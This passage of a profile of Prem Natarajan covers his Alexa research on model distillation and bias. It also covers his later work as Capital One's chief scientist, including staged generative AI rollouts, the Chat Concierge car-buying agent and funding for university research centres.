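A very small student model learns poorly from a very large teacher, so the team first distilled teachers of up to 2.3 billion parameters into a model with 170 million, then distilled that model into one with 17 million. The researchers trained the models further on labelled requests and compared them with a 2.3-billion-parameter teacher trained only on public text.

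| Model, after training on Alexa requests | Change in intent errors | Change in slot errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion parameters | −3.9% | −7.0% |
| 170 million parameters | −2.9% | −7.7% |
| 17 million parameters | +11.0% | +11.5% |

The 170-million-parameter model beat a model more than 13 times as large that had not been trained on real requests, so this training evidently mattered more than size. The model performed much worse when it was finally reduced to 17 million parameters, but the researchers used that size in the working assistant. They compared it there with 5-million-parameter models distilled from much smaller teachers. With the 17-million-parameter model, an automatic measure of user dissatisfaction fell by 3.7% and 4.9% in two regions. For requests outside the 500 most common, it fell by 10.3% and 7.5%.

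These are relative changes, and FitzGerald and colleagues do not give the underlying rates. If ten requests in a hundred had left users dissatisfied, a 3.7% reduction would lower that to about 9.6. The new models were larger than the ones they replaced, but in a separate check, the extra size alone improved accuracy by less than half a percent. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the better teachers. Each new model also handled nine languages instead of one.

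A second paper that year, *AlexaTM 20B* (Soltan, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), with Natarajan last of 16 authors, presented a much larger model. It had 20 billion parameters and was trained for 120 days on 128 graphics processors. Its encoder reads the whole input at once and its decoder writes the output, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had only a decoder, which reads from left to right. Given one example of the task, the Amazon model summarised German and Spanish news better than PaLM, which had 27 times as many parameters, and did about as well in English. It did much worse on arithmetic word problems, getting 6% right even when prompted to work step by step, against 19% for GPT-3.

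The model's greatest gains were in translation between languages with few translated texts to learn from. It scored 21.8 from Arabic to Tamil on a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 0.9 for an earlier specialised system. Its 12 languages included Tamil, Marathi, Hindi and English, the four that Natarajan grew up with.

Newer approaches have since replaced those in both papers. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version of the assistant built on large language models, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Most large language models since 2022 have used the decoder-only design that Soltan and colleagues argued against.

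### Sheep, goats and nurses

Natarajan's interest in bias began with the trouble that speech recognition systems had with his own speech. In an undated interview with Amazon, he recalled that call-centre engineers in the late 1990s divided callers into "sheep", whose speech the systems recognised easily, and "goats", whose speech they did not. He discovered that he was a goat: with the accent he had grown up with in India, he had to repeat the word "married" four or five times, and he eventually learned to pronounce it differently. The systems were also less reliable for women and for people calling from noisy places such as trucks.

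He gave his fullest account of the problem in mid-2020, in Amazon Science's *3 questions*. His first example concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, calculated from the contexts in which the word appears. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and one can do sums with them. Taking the vector for "doctor", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" ought to give "doctor" again, or a female doctor. The result is instead close to "nurse":

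doctor − man + woman ≈ nurse

Natarajan credited the example to Kai-Wei Chang, his co-author on the 2019 study of prejudice in generated text. Embeddings do absorb stereotypes from text, but this sum exaggerates them. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual software for such sums excludes the words in the question from the possible answers, so it could not have returned "doctor".

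Soltan and colleagues found more direct evidence two years later in Amazon's own 20-billion-parameter model. They had it continue sentences about different groups and listed the most common descriptions. For Black people these included "lazy", "stupid", "dirty" and "dumb" as well as "nice" and "kind", and they acknowledged a bias. They also tested whether the model could identify whom a pronoun referred to. With male pronouns, it was right 87% of the time when the correct answer matched the usual sex of people in an occupation, and 72% when it did not. They advised anyone using the model to first test it for bias in the intended task.

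Natarajan's other concern was what he called majoritarian bias. A system trained on data works best for the groups that supply most of it, so speakers of the most common dialect get the best service even if nobody intends it. He wanted Alexa to serve all its users equally well, regardless of where they lived, their dialect or their gender. He preferred adversarial methods, like those he had published with his students at USC, over other remedies because they could be applied on a large scale. He added that the next few years would show what worked best.

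Adversarial methods suit some of these factors better than others. Pitch has little to do with which English words a person is saying, so a recogniser can safely discard it. But a dialect changes the sounds and sometimes the words themselves, and a system has to learn those differences before it can disregard them. In the Amazon interview, Natarajan described the more direct remedy of training on millions of hours of untranscribed speech to cover many more ways of speaking.

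Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The researchers traced the gap mainly to the systems' acoustic models rather than to differences in grammar or vocabulary.

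The study tested Amazon's transcription service on long conversations, not Alexa on short commands, and speech recognition was outside Natarajan's remit, so it does not measure his own work. But his team's software took the recogniser's text as its input, so any similar gap in Alexa would have carried over into language understanding. The system that learned from rephrased requests might not have closed that gap, because it accepted a correction only after enough customers had produced the same pattern. A recognition error common in a small group could stay below that threshold.

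Later speech recognisers make far fewer errors overall, but more training data has not made them equally accurate for all speakers. In *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, Graham and Roll (2024) found that Whisper, trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, still did better with American accents than with British or Australian ones, and better with native speakers than with non-native speakers.

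### The fairness programme and the Partnership on AI

Natarajan helped launch a joint programme between Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. Amazon and the NSF announced in 2019 that the programme would provide $20 million over three years for academic research on fairness in AI. The first ten grants funded projects including methods for certifying AI systems as fair and a recommendation system for foster care. Natarajan hoped later rounds would bring in more varied ideas of what fairness means and produce data sets and tests that anyone could use.

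The law professor Yochai Benkler argued in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (Nature, 2019) that public research should be a counterweight to research paid for by industry, and that the NSF weakened that counterweight by lending its reputation to a programme that cost Amazon very little. Natarajan stressed in 2020 that the NSF selected the recipients, which is a good answer to the suspicion that Amazon would pick friendly researchers. It doesn't answer Benkler's broader complaint, because a company that helps pay for a programme can influence which questions get public money without choosing the grantees.

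A similar disagreement arose over the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded in 2016 to develop good practice with academics and campaigners. Natarajan joined its board early in 2020 as Amazon's representative. He said it had about 59 non-profit members, 24 academic institutions and 18 companies, which all shared the same values and many of the same concerns. He particularly valued its work on documenting how developers build and test their models.

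Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition used for mass surveillance. Non-profits outnumbered companies three to one, but the companies still decided what to build. Natarajan's examples of the Partnership's achievements were studies and guidelines that its members were free to ignore. Prasad also served on the board, according to Aspen Ideas.

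Natarajan became an IEEE Fellow on 1 January 2023, a few months before he left Amazon. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *44 SPS Members Elevated to Fellow* (2023) gives his citation as "for contributions to conversational AI systems, spoken language translation, and home voice-assistant systems". The society can elect at most one in a thousand of its voting members as fellows each year.

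## Chief scientist at Capital One since 2023

Natarajan joined Capital One, one of the largest credit card lenders in the United States, in spring 2023. In an interview from his first weeks there, which the company published on 24 May, he said he had looked for the industries where AI could affect the most lives and had chosen finance because money, and especially access to financial services, has a lasting effect on everyone. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that he had also wanted to return to building complete systems for people to use, as he had done earlier in his career.

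In mid-2026, Capital One's website listed him as executive vice president, chief scientist and head of enterprise AI. Fortune (2024) had called him head of enterprise data and AI. He still leads strategy, architecture, research and development for all the bank's data technologies as well as all its AI work, according to Columbia Engineering's profile. He remains on USC's computer science faculty and sits on Columbia Engineering's Board of Visitors. He has also been on the advisory board of the University of Virginia School of Data Science since 2023.

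His job is so broad that it is hard to credit him with particular systems. For example, Capital One's *Highlights from NVIDIA GTC AI Conference 2026* lists Milind Naphade, the head of AI foundations, and Ritesh Soni of the retail bank as the speakers on the company's agent software.

### Fraud models and language models

The bank relied on machine learning long before it used large language models. Its fraud models assess a card payment in the time it takes to swipe the card, too quickly for a person to review the decision. Natarajan told MIT Sloan Management Review that the bank had rebuilt its fraud platform around machine learning and that updating the models now took days instead of months. Faster updates matter because criminals change their methods when the old ones stop working. The interview appeared less than a year after he joined, so much of the rebuilding probably predates him.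 At a 2025 conference, he called AI-driven fraud a "shape-shifter" because it can adapt while interacting with the victim, according to PYMNTS's *A Matter of Trust*.

A fraud model makes one narrow prediction, and the bank later learns which payments were fraudulent. A large language model's output is much harder to check because it can be almost any text. Natarajan also pointed out that these models follow instructions for tasks they weren't explicitly trained to do, which he thought called for particular care.

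### Ordering uses by risk

In Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One's AI stairway to heaven*, Natarajan describes a range of uses for generative AI, from low-risk to high-risk. Tools for employees are near the low-risk end. For instance, an AI assistant helps the bank's service staff during calls, and they can ignore a bad suggestion before it reaches the customer. Booking a test drive is riskier because the software deals with the customer directly, but a wrong booking does little harm.

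Natarajan said the bank still used traditional machine learning for credit decisions, "with humans in the loop", meaning that people check or make a decision before it takes effect. He called generative AI in credit "more of a multiyear journey" because the bank first needed to understand the techniques and be able to predict how they would perform.

There are good reasons to put credit last. A conventional credit model uses a fixed set of facts, such as income and payment history, to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. US law forbids lenders from discriminating by race or sex and requires them to tell rejected applicants the main reasons. A bank can meet those duties more easily if it knows which facts a model used and how much each one counted. A language model, by contrast, can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

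The Euromoney interview is undated, but it dates the launch of the bank's car-buying assistant to "this year", which must be 2025. Natarajan does not appear to have commented publicly on credit since. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Capital One Pushes Deeper Into AI as Card Spending Grows* (2026) named generative and agentic AI as one of the bank's two expensive strategic priorities. That spending does not show that the bank has begun to use generative AI in lending, but his 2025 answer may be out of date.

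### From ten users to 20,000

Natarajan also limited risk by starting with very few users, and he told Euromoney, "In some sense, you could almost accuse us of being slow." The first pilot of the assistant for service staff had 10 people and lasted a couple of months. A couple of hundred people then used it for a few weeks, and the bank added features they asked for. The bank then expanded it to a couple of thousand people, and eventually to nearly all of its service staff, about 20,000 people.

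He had made the same case to Fortune in May 2024, saying the benefits of AI would last a long time and the bank could take the time to get it right. Other banks were cautious too. Citizens Financial Group had explored more than 90 uses of generative AI but put only two into production, and it did not yet let its customer service tool answer customers directly.

An example with invented numbers shows what pilots of this size can catch. Suppose each employee takes 30 calls a day and the assistant makes a serious mistake in one call in 10,000. The chance of the mistake occurring at least once in n calls is

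1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If the mistake happens at that rate only with callers who have a certain accent, and they make one call in a hundred, then n counts only their calls.

| Pilot | Total calls | Chance that the mistake occurs, if it can affect any caller | Chance that it occurs, if it affects only the small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 staff, 40 working days | 12,000 | 70% | 1% |
| 200 staff, 15 working days | 90,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |
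| 2,000 staff, 15 working days | 900,000 | almost 100% | 59% |

The general fault would probably turn up in the first pilot, but the fault affecting the small group would most likely go undetected in the first two. Even if it did occur, somebody would have to notice it and connect it with the accent. Starting small therefore doesn't replace deliberately testing a system on smaller groups of customers.

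### Chat Concierge

Chat Concierge, an assistant on car dealers' websites, was Capital One's first AI agent for customers. An AI agent uses a language model to plan steps and take actions as well as answer questions. For Chat Concierge, the bank customised Llama, Meta's family of open large language models, with its own data. According to Natarajan, this customisation was the key to making it more accurate.

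Capital One's *Driving the future of car buying with agentic AI* describes several agents that divide the work. If a customer writes that she wants a newer car, the software first asks about the make, model and year. She can compare cars in the dealer's stock. When she wants to drive one, the software confirms which car she means and drafts a plan for booking the test drive.

The software then checks the plan for errors and hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. It also simulates the plan to see whether the result would break any of the policies and business rules. For example, a rule about opening hours should stop a plan to book a visit while the dealer is closed. The software explains the plan to the customer in everyday language so that she can correct any misunderstanding. It can then make the appointment through the dealer's customer records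 system.

Checking a plan before acting on it is sensible, because a booking has a time, a place and a car that software can compare with the rules. But the benefit depends on how independent the checker is of the planner. If 5 plans in 100 were wrong and the checker caught 90% of them, 1 plan in every 200 would be wrong and still get through. More would get through if the planner and the checker shared a base model and tended to make the same mistakes. Capital One does not give the actual rates.

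At launch, people behind the scenes also checked important outputs. According to Euromoney, they might check that the assistant had not suggested an appointment at midnight on a Sunday, or review the tone and language of longer replies. Natarajan said at the 2025 conference that the bank always used a human in the loop as a guardrail, and that people would always be involved, as customers as well as reviewers. Customers are a weaker safeguard, though, because they may notice a wrong appointment time but not a better financing option that the assistant never mentioned.

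Chat Concierge lets customers explore financing options and estimates what their old car is worth, which also complicates the claim that it is low-risk. It doesn't decide who gets a loan, but a poor estimate or a misleading comparison could cost a customer far more than a missed appointment.

Kell (2025) reports in *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?* that by December 2025 the bank had made the assistant respond five times as fast. Neither that article nor the bank's report on its March 2026 conference talks mentions whether people still check the assistant's output. Having somebody approve every reply would slow the conversation, so any remaining checks probably cover only selected outputs or happen afterwards.

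Natarajan also told Kell that Chat Concierge was 55% more successful at turning enquiries into sales. The figure covers only the first quarter of 2025 and compares the assistant with one unnamed competitor, according to Capital One's announcement of an industry award. If the competitor's product turned 10 of every 100 enquiries into sales, Chat Concierge would have turned 15 or 16. The announcement doesn't give the number of enquiries or show that the two products served similar dealers, so the assistant may not account for the whole difference. The figure also doesn't measure whether buyers got better deals.

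### Building its own systems

Natarajan wants the bank to build its own AI systems instead of buying finished products. He told Kell that the bank could make Chat Concierge faster because "we build our own stack". Building its own systems also lets the bank train models on its own data and reuse its software. By March 2026 the bank had adapted the car-buying framework to summarise customer service calls about fraud and help staff document them. Capital One said only that this use "shows promise".

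Shared software can also make agents easier to control. TWIML AI's *How Capital One Delivers Multi-Agent Systems with Rashmi Shetty*, a podcast the bank sponsored, describes a platform that separates an agent's design from the controls on it while it runs. But a flaw in the shared framework could affect every product that uses it.

Capital One started with Meta's model when it built Chat Concierge, so it did not build everything itself. Citizens, a smaller bank, relied on its existing suppliers, Microsoft and Amazon, because much of the infrastructure was already in place. Building in-house makes the most sense for companies that, like Capital One, have plenty of data and engineers and many possible uses for the same software.

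### Safeguards and evidence

In a 2024 interview with VEDP, Virginia's economic development agency, Natarajan said culture was perhaps the most important safeguard because it shapes what people do in practice. He wanted a sense of responsibility at every stage from research to refinement. In 2023, he had said that teams should include people with varied perspectives from the design stage on. He also recommended that companies "relentlessly test, test, test, and test again", looking explicitly for the majoritarian bias he had described at Amazon.

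In *AI Insight Forum Remarks*, Natarajan (2023) described the bank's more formal controls to US senators. Banks use model risk management to evaluate and validate models before use and to govern them afterwards. Capital One also has procedures for fair lending and data privacy. He argued that this framework served banks and customers well and was flexible enough for new technology. As an executive of a regulated bank, he had an interest in persuading the senators that the existing controls were sufficient.

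That framework would be harder to apply to systems that learn from everyday use, as Alexa did from rephrased requests. Natarajan has long been enthusiastic about such systems, though he told VEDP that AI able to adapt in the field would take some time to arrive. If a model changes after the bank has validated it, the earlier test results may no longer reflect how it behaves, so the bank would have to keep testing it or limit how far it could change.

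Neither his Senate statement nor the bank's descriptions of Chat Concierge give results by customer group, so outsiders cannot tell whether his tests for majoritarian bias found problems or whether the bank fixed any. Chat Concierge runs on public websites, so researchers could test it by asking the same questions in different dialects, though they could not test the bank's credit models that way.

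Much of the recent coverage comes from companies with an interest in the bank's success. Capital One paid for *Why Does a Bank Need a Chief Scientist?* (Machinchick, 2026), a profile of Natarajan in IEEE Spectrum. NVIDIA, which supplies computing hardware to the bank, promotes his appearance on its podcast in *Capital One Banks on AI for Financial Services*. Euromoney and Fortune are more independent, but their articles rely mainly on his own account of the systems.

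Fortune reported in 2024 that Evident Insights, a research firm that compares banks' use of AI, had placed Capital One at the forefront of AI innovation with JPMorgan Chase and Royal Bank of Canada. Capital One and Bank of America together filed two-thirds of the patents Evident counted in the year to June 2022, before Natarajan arrived. The firm's Evident AI Index compares banks on talent, innovation, leadership and transparency. These are signs of how much a bank invests in AI and how openly it discusses it, but they do not measure how accurately or fairly its systems treat customers.

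### Money for universities

Capital One has funded several university research centres since Natarajan joined. In March 2024 it committed $3 million to a Center for AI and Responsible Financial Innovation (CAIRFI) at Columbia, according to Columbia Engineering's *Capital One and Columbia University Launch Center for AI* (2024). The money will pay for doctoral fellowships, research projects and events over five years. Capital One also gave USC $3 million for a Center for Responsible AI and Decision Making in Finance, which opened in April 2024, and helped set up a centre at the University of Illinois that works on the safety of generative AI, knowledge systems and cybersecurity.

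Capital One and the University of Virginia's engineering school agreed a $4.5 million partnership in October 2025, according to Information Charlottesville's *Capital One makes $2 million gift to UVA Engineering for AI center* (2025). The partnership includes a research centre in a future building and fellowships for doctoral students. Separately, the bank promised the National Science Foundation's AI research institutes $1 million a year for five years from 2025.

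Natarajan has a position at three of these universities, although his seat at Virginia is in the data science school and the bank's partnership there is with the engineering school. The bank is paying for research on responsible AI in its own industry, so Yochai Benkler's objection to Amazon's fairness grants applies here too. Such ties between companies and universities are common, however, and the centres may well produce useful research.

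### Artificial general intelligence

In the MIT Sloan Management Review interview, published in January 2024, Natarajan said the biggest misconception about AI was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is around the corner". AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but he pointed out that people wrongly assume they all mean the same thing by the term. He thought it appropriate to be "very guarded and very concerned" about how society should respond, but he expected people to prevail because they had overcome so much before.

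AI has advanced a lot since then. METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about 27 hours. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. People still disagree about what counts as AGI, so that part of his answer holds up. His doubt that it was close looks much weaker, although he did not say how many years he had in mind. In his 2025 interviews with Euromoney and Fortune, he talked about using agents and did not return to the question.

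His reason for optimism can also be challenged. People overcame many earlier dangers by making mistakes and learning from them. He introduced AI at Capital One the same way, starting with ten users and leaving credit decisions until last. That approach works if the early mistakes are small and somebody can stop the system. It is less reassuring for a technology that many companies are developing at once, because one company's caution does not slow the others.
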